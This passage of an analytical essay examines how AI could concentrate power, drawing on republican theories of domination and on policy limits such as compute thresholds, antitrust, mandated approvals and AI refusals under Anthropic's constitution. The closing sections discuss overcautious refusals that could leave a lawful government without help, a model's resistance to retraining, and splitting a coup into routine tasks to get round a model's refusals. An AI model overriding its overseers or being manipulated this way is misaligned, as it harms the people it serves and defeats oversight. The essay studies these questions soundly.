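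Differences between real companies suggest the same. Meta's AI laboratory probably used nearly as much compute as Anthropic in December 2025, and the ranges of the two estimates overlap. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI described Meta as spending heavily to catch up, while Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. Researchers, training data, earlier choices about what to build and luck may have contributed to the difference.

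Hardware still limits what an actor can do. Someone who stole the best model but had only a hundred chips could not run a tax office with it. This limit may matter more in the future. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. On those assumptions, their share would reach about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Everyone else would by then have almost 50 times as much compute as at the start, and might not notice that their share had shrunk until they wanted to do something on the same scale as the two companies.

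### Who can use the strongest systems

People without a data centre can rent a model from its developer, or download an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run. A developer can cut off customers who rent its model, but it can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. How much independence open-weight models give their users depends partly on how good those models are.

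In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models overall. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so the gap between countries is also relevant. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reported in October that the United States was about six and a half months ahead, despite using 16 times as much compute for training. Heffernan was writing for a trading-news site, so the figures deserve some caution, but they suggest that a very large lead in hardware had produced a fairly small lead in models.

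The lag in a particular field can be much longer than the average. Heffernan also reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was well below the best American models at cybersecurity. The real lag is probably also longer than the measured one, because the measurement leaves out unreleased internal models.

Developers have also begun to withhold abilities from most of their customers. According to Axios, OpenAI said in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full cybersecurity capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's verification programme for Claude Mythos has a similar effect. Two customers can thus pay for the same model but be able to do very different things with it. When a model refuses a request, a customer without special access may get further with a less capable open-weight model that does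 not refuse.

Getting the best AI model six months late would matter little to a hospital that wants to summarise patients' records, because staff could keep typing the summaries until they had the same tool as everyone else. In cybersecurity, six months might be decisive. An attacker with sole access to the best model could find flaws in a country's payment system, use them before anyone else knew they existed, and leave hidden ways to get back in. If the defenders had the model first, they could spend those six months repairing the flaws.

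What matters is whether the leader can do something during the lag that others can't undo when they catch up. An election takes place on one day, and a party that gets better persuasion software the following spring can't run the campaign again. The lag also matters more if the leader can use its model to build the next one, since the followers may then always be six months behind a model that is improving faster. (Six months' progress in a fast year can be a bigger gap than a year's progress in a slow one, so a lag that stays constant in months doesn't mean the gap in ability is constant.)

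Open weights don't give everyone the same ability even when there is no lag. A small charity and a cloud company can download the same file, but only the cloud company can run a hundred thousand copies of it tomorrow.

### Who achieves more

The best evidence on how far AI-assisted activity converts into results comes from programming, because programmers leave records of most of what they do. Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared AI's effect on coding activity with its effect on finished software. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary, AI raised activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

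Suppose some programmers used to make 100 changes to their code for every ten releases. With increases of this size, they would make 280 changes for every 13 releases, or about 22 changes per release instead of ten. (The 180% is the top of a range, so the typical gap may be smaller.)

The most likely explanation is that writing code was only one of several things that took time. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and fix what users complain about, as the backlog after the Bun port showed. Other possible explanations are that AI breaks the same work into more and smaller changes, which would raise activity without adding anything, and that some of the extra code belongs to projects not yet released.

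Downloads depend on users as well. If every developer released a third more apps, people would not have a third more hours to try them. A developer whose output rose while everyone else's stayed the same might gain many users, but a lot of them would come from other developers. So a few developers could gain a great deal at the expense of the rest while the average barely moved. To find out whether AI was concentrating ability, researchers would need to know who made the successful releases before and after, and whether the leaders' advantage over the rest had grown.

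The study also measured ordinary software development, in which AI assists people in their existing jobs, so it is weaker evidence about what a company could do if it reorganised everything around a large AI workforce. But it suggests that the people who decide which code to release would gain power in such a company.

### Capability and institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect such bottlenecks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that capability is different from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today are born with much the same brains as people several thousand years ago, but are vastly more powerful because of the technology and institutions they have inherited. On this view, what even a very clever AI system can do depends on what people connect it to and allow it to decide.

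Narayanan and Kapoor also separate inventing a method from making products with it, and both from changing how organisations work. The last step is usually the slowest. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, once they had redesigned the building and the work so that each machine had its own motor. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, people have good reasons to go slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital.

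One of their testable predictions was that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are some evidence against this, because AI beat professional canvassers at getting people to give up money. But the money came from a £1 bonus and went to a children's charity, so many of the donors probably thought they were doing what they wanted.

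The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the most important user of AI may be able to adopt it without waiting for anyone else. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a company that uses its models to speed up its own research, while the public has only weaker versions. The company doesn't need a medical regulator's licence, and its customers don't need to change their habits. It already has the computers, staff who know how to use the models, and managers who want the research done. By the time hospitals and courts have worked out how to use last year's model, the company might have a new one that could help those institutions much more, or help the company get round them.

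The surveys at OpenAI make the first part of this scenario fairly plausible, since many researchers there would rather lose a large share of their colleagues than their AI agents. The surveys don't establish the rest, because research also needs chips, experiments that take months, and people with good ideas. A company with a very capable model would also still have to sell something, obey the law and get electricity.

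Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about most of the economy, and their argument is a good reason not to treat a test score as a measure of power. But slow adoption doesn't necessarily keep power widely shared, because institutions don't slow every actor equally. Suppose AI could double what any organisation does, and one company adapts in a year while everyone else takes 20. For most of those 20 years, the average organisation would have changed very little, and the gap between it and the company would be larger than if everyone had adapted at once.

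### The AI Power Disparity Index

If hardware, access and output each show only part of how power is distributed, an index could combine them. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a 2025 paper by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes an index that would track how AI changes the distribution of power. It sets out the concepts and a procedure for choosing indicators, but gives no scores.

The index starts from pairs of actors. For each pair, it would describe A's power over B with six entries:

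(bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

The first four come from Dahl. Bases are A's resources, and means are the ways A can use them. Scope is the part of B's behaviour that A can affect, and degree is how much A can change the probability that B does a particular thing. Kim and colleagues add what it costs A to influence B and what it costs B to comply or refuse. For example, if a government has power over an AI company, the base might be its authority to pass laws, the means might be a new safety law, and the scope might be the company's testing. The degree would be high if the law made the company much more likely to test its models.

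Kim and colleagues begin with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. Experts from each group would choose the indicators over several rounds of anonymous surveys, with a summary of everyone's answers after each round. Anonymity matters because a professor or a charity worker might otherwise defer to someone from a large company. The final index would include a profile of each actor, scores for each pair of actors and a written report. Kim and colleagues don't want the disparities in power to fall to zero, since they think a government should have more power than a company to make regulations.

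This structure avoids some of the mistakes in Cline's formula. It has no entry for power in general, and it includes the people under pressure as well as those applying it. Kim and colleagues accept that the entries may not be comparable, which was Dahl's difficulty too. One actor may have larger resources while another has better means of using them, and the framework does not determine which advantage is worth more.

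The index could measure ability or holdings, depending on which entries the experts manage to fill in. Bases are holdings. Degree and cost are much closer to ability, but they require someone to estimate what B would have done otherwise. Money and chips are easier to count, so there is a risk that the index will mostly record them. Kim and colleagues already rely on bases to judge where disparities are growing. They cite cheaper hardware, rising private investment and the wide availability of capable models, describe all three as changes in bases, and conclude that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups. That may well be true, but cheaper hardware and widely available models could also make universities and charities more capable.

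Counting press releases has been suggested as a possible, though admittedly imperfect, indicator of an actor's means of influencing politics. For example, a company that got a law changed with one telephone call would score low on this measure.

The index also leaves out some of the power that matters most here. Kim and colleagues limit it to power that somebody exercises over others, so it might not count the power of a small group that could replace most of its staff but had not yet done so. Comparing actors in pairs could also miss coalitions. A company might be able to resist a union, a regulator or a cloud supplier alone, but not all of them together. Treating the technology sector as one actor would hide that Anthropic rents its computers from its competitors, though Kim and colleagues allow for dividing the sector into separate companies.

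### Signs of concentrated ability

Researchers could detect concentrated ability directly by taking a particular operation, such as paying a country's pensions or training a new AI model, and estimating the size of the smallest group that could keep it going for a year if everyone else left. This is a better measure than the number of employees, many of whom may be easy to replace. If the smallest group at a pensions agency shrank from 2,000 people to 20 while the payroll stayed the same, the agency's chief would have much more freedom to act, but employment statistics would not show the change.

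An observer could count how many people must agree before an AI company's strongest internal model starts a task. If only two must agree, those two can direct whatever the model can do, however many engineers the company employs. An outside auditor could find much of the evidence in access logs and approval rules, without learning how the model works.

It matters just as much who can halt the operation, how quickly, and for how long. A cloud company might be able to stop a customer's AI agents within minutes, while a court might need weeks and a legislature a year. Some halts last only until the customer finds another supplier. The Department of War needed more than six months to replace Claude, whereas a customer that could switch in an afternoon would have little to fear from any one supplier.

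Records of past stoppages are useful, but they omit plans that leaders dropped because somebody would have stopped them. Tests can provide better evidence. Hospitals check their emergency generators by disconnecting from the mains, and a ministry could similarly run for a day without its AI supplier, or without a tenth of its officials. Such a test would also show whether a legal power to halt works in practice.

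Suppose the pensions agency needs only 20 people, so its chief can do much more than before with the same staff, but its supplier, the courts and its data centre staff can each still stop a payment run. She then moves the software onto a few thousand chips of her own, hires a data centre crew that answers to her, and persuades the legislature to exempt the agency from court orders. Those outsiders could no longer block her, but her agency's share of the world's AI compute would still round to zero.

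## Whether to limit the ability or only its use

Suppose a company's AI systems pay a country's pensions, process its taxes and balance its electricity grid, and the government would need a year to replace them. The company could switch them off tomorrow and keep them off until parliament repealed any law the company disliked. It has never done this or hinted that it might, because its directors think elected governments should govern. When parliament raises the tax on AI companies, the company pays the higher rate.

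Parliament could make it illegal to switch the systems off for political reasons, which would limit how the company may use its ability. Or it could try to take the ability away, for instance by paying a second supplier to stand ready. The second option costs more, and so far the company has done nothing wrong. Whether it is worth the money depends partly on whether an unused ability does any harm.

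### Power that nobody uses

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known defender of the view that it does. He belongs to the *republican* tradition in political theory, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Republicans object to *domination*, which means being subject to another's unchecked ability to interfere, whether or not anyone uses it. Their standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still dominated, because his master could change his mind at any time.

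Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the modern example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but lets her say what she likes at election time. In his terms she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks with her employer's permission. Pettit counts firing her as interference, along with removing an option, deceiving someone about it, or credibly threatening to do either.

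He thinks protection can be incomplete, as long as people can look one another in the eye without anyone's power to interfere giving them reason for fear or deference. It has to cover the choices that matter most for living well in their society, such as what they say, where they live and whom they associate with. The law defines these choices, but social disapproval may sometimes be enough to protect them.

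Pettit adds that an actor dominates others only if it knows that it can interfere with them. A firm that could halt a rival's factory by withholding an obscure valve, but hasn't realised it, doesn't yet dominate the rival. It would once one of its engineers worked this out, even if nobody at the rival knew.

He also assumes that the domination of a group matters only because of what it does to individuals. In the case of the AI company, the country's citizens are therefore the ones with a complaint. They elect the parliament, but its laws last only as long as the company's directors tolerate them.

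Others think the harm begins when someone uses the power. *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett, 2019) describes a view usually associated with Isaiah Berlin, that people are free as long as nobody actually frustrates their choices. On this view, the citizens have lost nothing yet. A more careful version also includes the risk of use. If there is a 1% chance each year that the directors or their successors will use their power, the chance of their using it at least once in 50 years is about 40%. Someone who cared only about use could still think that risk worth preventing.

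The two views give different answers when the risk is negligible. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, mentions the philosopher Matthew Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could overpower everyone but prefers to live alone, foraging and meditating. Kramer thinks the giant dominates people without making them any less free.

Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit's paper sets out to answer, holds a third view. Kolodny objects mainly to *subordination*, in which one person ranks as another's inferior. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks that greater power subordinates people only if it registers with the people involved, for instance because the stronger party uses or welcomes it or the weaker party submits. If the AI company's chief executive refused to use or welcome her power, and the citizens refused to defer to her, she would no longer subordinate them on Kolodny's view.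 She would still dominate them on Pettit's view, because she could still cut off their pensions.

A law that only forbids the company to use its power has a flaw that Parliament can see without settling this dispute. The company could make the country ungovernable as soon as a court tried to enforce the law. The law would therefore work only while the directors chose to obey it, and the country would still depend on their goodwill, as it did before.

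A law against using an ability may be enough to restrain a weaker actor. Ingham and Lovett imagine two friends, a man and a woman, who share a house. He is strong enough to hold her captive, but he would go to prison for it. This check on his ability means he doesn't dominate her. Republican theorists can accept a limit on use as long as the powerful can't get away with ignoring it.

### Simpson's objection

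If an unused ability is enough for domination, far too much may count as domination. Dowding pointed out in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem* that for any person, some group of others could always stop her from doing a given thing. Years later, Simpson turned this into a dilemma for Pettit.

Pettit relies on the state to protect citizens from one another. A state strong enough to do this could also dominate them, so he relies on the people to control it by voting, protesting and, if all else fails, rebelling. But the people are mostly individuals who could act together if they had to, not an organisation with a single will. If the ability to act together gives them power over the state, it also gives them power over each individual, since a crowd that can bring down a government can burn down one person's house. If it doesn't, nobody controls the state, and the state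 dominates everyone.

Simpson illustrates this with three masters and a slave. No master can overpower the slave alone, but any two can. At first, one master wants to attack him and the other two refuse to help. Each of these two clearly dominates the slave, because he is safe only until one of them changes his mind. Then the first master becomes kind as well. An attack would now require two masters to change their minds, but the slave still depends on his masters' goodwill and would be wise to flatter them.

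Simpson argues that everyone who lives among other people, including kings and generals, is in a similar position. This would be true even in a society of saints, because only their good character would restrain them, and Pettit doesn't count good character as protection. Simpson concludes that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue and so can't consist in the absence of domination.

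### Why most coalitions can't act

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, agree that goodwill isn't protection, but they deny that every group strong enough to overpower someone is able to do it. Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past the homes of many people, any two of whom are together strong enough to overpower her. For two who want to attack her to do it together, each must know that the other wants to, and know that the other knows, and they need an obvious plan, such as a place to wait for her. Finding out what the other wants is risky, because someone who asks his neighbours to help him attack her may well be reported to the police.

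Lovett and Pettit call such a pair a merely potential team. The members of a *capable team* would recognise a shared wish if they had one, and would know how to act on it. White customers in a southern American café in the early twentieth century could be a capable team. They dominated a Black visitor even when nobody told him to leave, because they all knew that if one of them did, the others would help to force him out.

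The people of a healthy democracy may be able to act together against their government. If it abused its power, protesters could expect others to back them, and civic groups could organise the resistance. But the same people would probably condemn anyone who tried to turn them against a randomly chosen citizen. Lovett and Pettit therefore think the people can control the state without dominating each other.

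Ingham and Lovett make a similar argument with game theory. Suppose two people would each gain 10 from stopping a third person from doing something. Taking part costs each of them 3, and they succeed only if both take part. Their gains are:

| | Second takes part | Second stays out |
|---|---|---|
| First takes part | 7 and 7 | −3 and 0 |
| First stays out | 0 and −3 | 0 and 0 |

Both will take part if each expects the other to, but if each expects the other to stay out, both will stay out, even if the gain rises from 10 to 1,000. Ingham and Lovett say that a group can stop someone only if its members would act when each cared enough. Groups of strangers mostly fail this test. In larger groups, people may also hope that others will do the work.

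They also test whether an ability is unchecked by asking if anyone would behave differently were it common knowledge that the powerful party would never use it. If nobody would, people could already ignore the possibility of its use. The woman in the shared house, for example, would carry on as before. But when the law let a husband stop his wife from taking a job, employers had less reason to recruit her and she had less reason to train, even if she was certain that he would never object. Common knowledge that he would never object would have changed what she and employers did, so he dominated her.

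The AI company probably fails this test. If everyone were certain that it would never switch off the pensions, ministers might stop consulting its directors before drafting a bill, and foreign investors might lend to the country at lower interest rates.

The replies are convincing about strangers in a park, but less so about Simpson's masters. Lovett and Pettit concede that the masters might find it very easy to form a team, and that the slave would then have reason to fear them. They say he fears the probability that his masters will acquire an ability, not an ability they already have. But it seems odd for his freedom to depend on whether the masters have already worked out how to act together. Simpson continued the exchange in *Freedom and Trust* (2019).

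### If coalitions became unnecessary

The replies depend on how hard it is for people to act together. A leader with a loyal AI workforce would not need to find willing partners, agree on a plan with them or worry that one would call the police. In Ingham and Lovett's terms, the group would have shrunk to a single member, and they think one person who could interfere, and wanted to enough, would usually do so.

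This wouldn't refute the replies. The strangers in the park would still dominate nobody, and republicans would say that the leader dominates everyone he could overpower. But the replies also made the world seem fairly safe, because most people who might want to overpower others would need help they couldn't get. If AI could replace the people whose cooperation they now need, we would lose that reassurance.

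AI might also make it easier for people to form coalitions. For example, a service could privately ask every resident of a town whether they would join in driving out an unpopular family, and remove the risk of asking by telling them the answer only if enough people said yes. The same service could tell citizens how many others would join a protest against a cancelled election, so it would strengthen popular control as well as mobs. A lot would depend on who ran it and which questions they allowed.

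A government could instead use AI to keep citizens from becoming a capable team. Lovett and Pettit accept that people may be unable to control a government that intimidates them, or may be too indifferent to try. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could identify likely organisers early enough to stop them. If it did, many citizens might privately want to resist but each expect to be alone. The people would then have no power over the state, which is the second half of Simpson's dilemma.

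Some writers think AI already dominates people in less dramatic ways. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms threaten republican liberty because they can influence how people think and behave, while those people have little power over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes warehouse and delivery workers whose hours and jobs depend on standards that an algorithm sets, and who typically cannot contest its decisions. Theorists disagree about whether a system can itself dominate anyone. Most republicans would say the firm dominates the workers through the algorithm. This answer is more useful for limiting that power, since the firm can change the algorithm.

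### Limits on what an actor holds

Resources are the easiest thing to limit because officials can count them. They can inspect a data centre's chips, measure its electricity use and look up who owns a company's shares before anyone has misused anything. Two inspectors will usually get the same answer, and a company can tell in advance whether it is complying. To decide whether a company *could* override the government, an inspector would have to guess how ministers, engineers and rivals would behave, and the company's lawyers would dispute those guesses.

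The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers may exceed this threshold, but they then have extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents. Officials can use this simple count to decide which models to investigate in more depth, which is probably the best use for it.

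A fixed threshold becomes a worse guide as methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computing to get the same results. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train this year would take 10²⁵ next year and about 3 × 10²⁴ the year after. By then, a model with the same abilities would be well below the threshold.

Governments can also use antitrust law to break up a company or block a merger. How a breakup affects the company's power depends on how they divide it. If parliament split the AI company into one firm for pensions, one for taxes and one for the grid, each could still cause a crisis on its own. If it instead created three firms that could each do all three jobs, with capacity to spare, the government could turn to the other two whenever one made a threat.

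The three firms could still threaten the government together. Ingham and Lovett argue that laws against collusion stop firms from working out how to coordinate, even though acting jointly remains possible. AI might work this out for them. If all three firms let copies of the same model negotiate their contracts, the copies might settle on the same demands without anyone meeting.

The main objection to limiting how much an actor can hold is that this can restrict harmless actors and miss dangerous ones. A cap on chips would stop a laboratory from running a huge climate model, but it wouldn't restrict a pensions agency that needed only a few thousand chips to escape everyone's control. It would also leave companies in other countries free to grow. The case for a cap is strongest where ability rises with the amount held, as when a company wants to run millions of copies of a model at once.

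### Wider access

Sharing access leaves the strongest actor as capable as before but gives other people the means to match it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues that a few companies are starting to decide, in the name of safety, who may work on the most advanced AI. He wants public and philanthropic money to fund a "research commons", where scientists could use the best models and enough computing power without joining one of these companies.

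One of Konwinski's examples is a policy under which Anthropic could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic dropped it after researchers complained. He thinks the policy was bad, but that the real problem was the company's assumption that it was entitled to set it. His complaint resembles Pettit's about the indulgent employer, because the researchers get good answers again but still depend on Anthropic's permission.

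Wide access could spread dangerous abilities. Suppose a model could help someone start a pandemic, and each organisation with unrestricted access had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of using it that way or letting it reach someone who would. With three such organisations, the annual risk would be 0.003%. With 10,000, it would be almost 10%. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but argues that this is a reason for more researchers to study it. This is a good argument for giving more researchers access, but a much weaker one for letting everybody download the model.

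Wider access also does little for people who lack the means to use it. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons wouldn't match the largest companies' budgets, though he hopes scarcity would lead its researchers to ideas the companies had overlooked.

A government can sometimes escape a company's power without making the model public. In the pensions example, it could require the company to deposit a working copy of its systems with the central bank, and train enough staff to run it on reserve hardware. If the company then switched off the pensions, the disruption would last an afternoon instead of a year. The company would be as rich and capable as before, and terrorists would be no closer to having the model. But the government would now hold a very capable AI system itself, and citizens might want to know who controlled it.

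### Limits on acting alone

Simpson mentions a nuclear strike that requires three officials to turn their keys at the same moment. None of them can launch the missiles alone, but the missiles are no less destructive. A law could similarly require an AI company to get an outside body's consent before cutting off a public service or giving its strongest internal model a new kind of task.

An outside auditor who can only write reports is a weaker check than a second party whose approval is required, but the auditor may discover that such approval is needed. 80,000 Hours thinks that auditing what developers have trained their AI to do is among the more tractable ways to reduce the risk of extreme concentration. It also warns that people in authority might remove such safeguards when they became inconvenient.

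How easily they could do so depends on the safeguard's legal force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on what it calls super intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

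The EU's AI Act, which is binding, lets the European Commission demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and, where necessary, require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer therefore doesn't have sole control over whether its model stays on the European market. The Commission would find these powers harder to use if European hospitals and tax offices couldn't function without the model, because withdrawing it would hurt them as much as the developer.

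The Act is mainly about risky products, not who holds power. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that its scrutiny tends to fall on particular uses of AI, after developers have already made the decisions that concentrate power. They propose checks and balances among four "societal actors": people, the state, enterprises and some AI systems. Dividing authority makes sense, but treating an AI system as an actor alongside the company that runs it could make the company's power harder to see.

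The strongest objection to this kind of limit is that it moves power to the overseer. Ingham and Lovett argue that democratic control in general relocates discretion more than it eliminates it. An agency that could halt any AI model could halt one that a newspaper was using to investigate the agency's own minister. The Department of War's treatment of Anthropic shows that governments can use powers meant for one purpose to punish a company for something else.

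A legislature can reduce this danger by separating the power to stop a model from the power to direct it. If the agency can halt a company's model but can't give it orders, and must justify each halt to a court within a week, it gains much less power than it would by taking over the company. But requiring more approvals also causes delay. If three bodies must approve an urgent repair to the electricity grid, and each has an independent 90% chance of approving in time, the chance that all three do so is only about 73%.

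### AI that refuses

The last kind of limit changes what the AI will do when someone gives it an order, and leaves the chips, the access and the approval rules alone. The most prominent example is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026. It describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it to train them.

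One concern in the constitution is that individuals or small groups, including Anthropic, could use AI to concentrate power illegitimately. Replacing human helpers with AI might remove an important check, so Claude is meant to provide that check instead. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the constitution's comparison of Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters and an employee who might refuse to break antitrust law. Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

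Claude isn't asked to obstruct everyone who wants more power, since candidates and companies often seek it legitimately. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a process widely recognised as fair, such as an election, or through fraud or coercion. It should also consider whether the power will remain subject to checks such as courts and a free press, and whether the person is acting openly.

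Suppose a minister asks Claude to plan the arrest of the judges due to rule on his election. If Claude refuses, he can't overcome the refusal by changing his mind or dismissing anyone. The refusal therefore limits what he can do with Claude, and republicans could count it as a check that doesn't depend on his goodwill. But he may find another model that will help.

As a check on Anthropic itself, the passage is more like a master's promise to be kind, because Anthropic trains Claude and can rewrite the constitution. According to the Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI*, the constitution is in practice a tool for shaping the model's behaviour and not a source of legal liability. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that it covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-purpose models, so a specialised model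 might have different rules.

The constitution also limits how far Claude may go in opposing Anthropic. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's summary, lists as Claude's first priority not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI at the technology's present stage. Claude may refuse as a conscientious objector, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage the work or resist retraining. These limits are reasonable because developers can't yet be sure that a model's values are what they intended, and a model that fought its developers whenever it judged them illegitimate would be very dangerous if its judgment were faulty. But the limits also mean that people at Anthropic who wanted an obedient model could train the refusals out, and Claude wouldn't try to stop them.

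A soldier's refusal is harder to remove in advance than Claude's. The general didn't choose the soldier's parents, friends or religion, and can't change his conscience before giving the order. The soldier can also see the crowd he has been told to shoot at, while Claude may see only a small part of a plan. A request to schedule forty vans for Tuesday morning looks the same whether the vans will carry voters or prisoners, so an official could divide a coup into hundreds of routine tasks and get Claude's help with most of them.

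A model could also refuse when it should help. If a government postponed an election for a month after an earthquake, Claude would have to judge whether this was a reasonable precaution or the start of a dictatorship, possibly without knowing what had happened in the past year. Many copies of Claude would tend to make the same judgment, so a mistake could leave every ministry of a lawful government without help at once. Anthropic would also gain power as the government relied more on Claude, because Anthropic would choose what Claude treated as legitimate.

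A constitution restrains its authors more if they can't easily change it. But in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz thinks it is far too early for Anthropic to make this one hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft on extremely hard questions and circumstances will change quickly. That seems right, and it leaves Anthropic with the final say over the document for now.

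Simpson thought that people protected by others always depend on their protectors' will, but he allowed that a machine might protect people without this dependence. An AI that refused to help with a coup and that nobody could retrain would come close to such a machine. But nobody could correct it if it was wrong about what counts as a coup.

As a middle option, a law could require an independent auditor to test each new version of a model with realistic requests to help rig an election, and forbid the company to use any version that complied, even internally. Anthropic could then no longer remove the refusals on its own. But whoever designed the test would decide which concentrations of power counted as illegitimate, and a government that designed it could leave out its own concentration of power.
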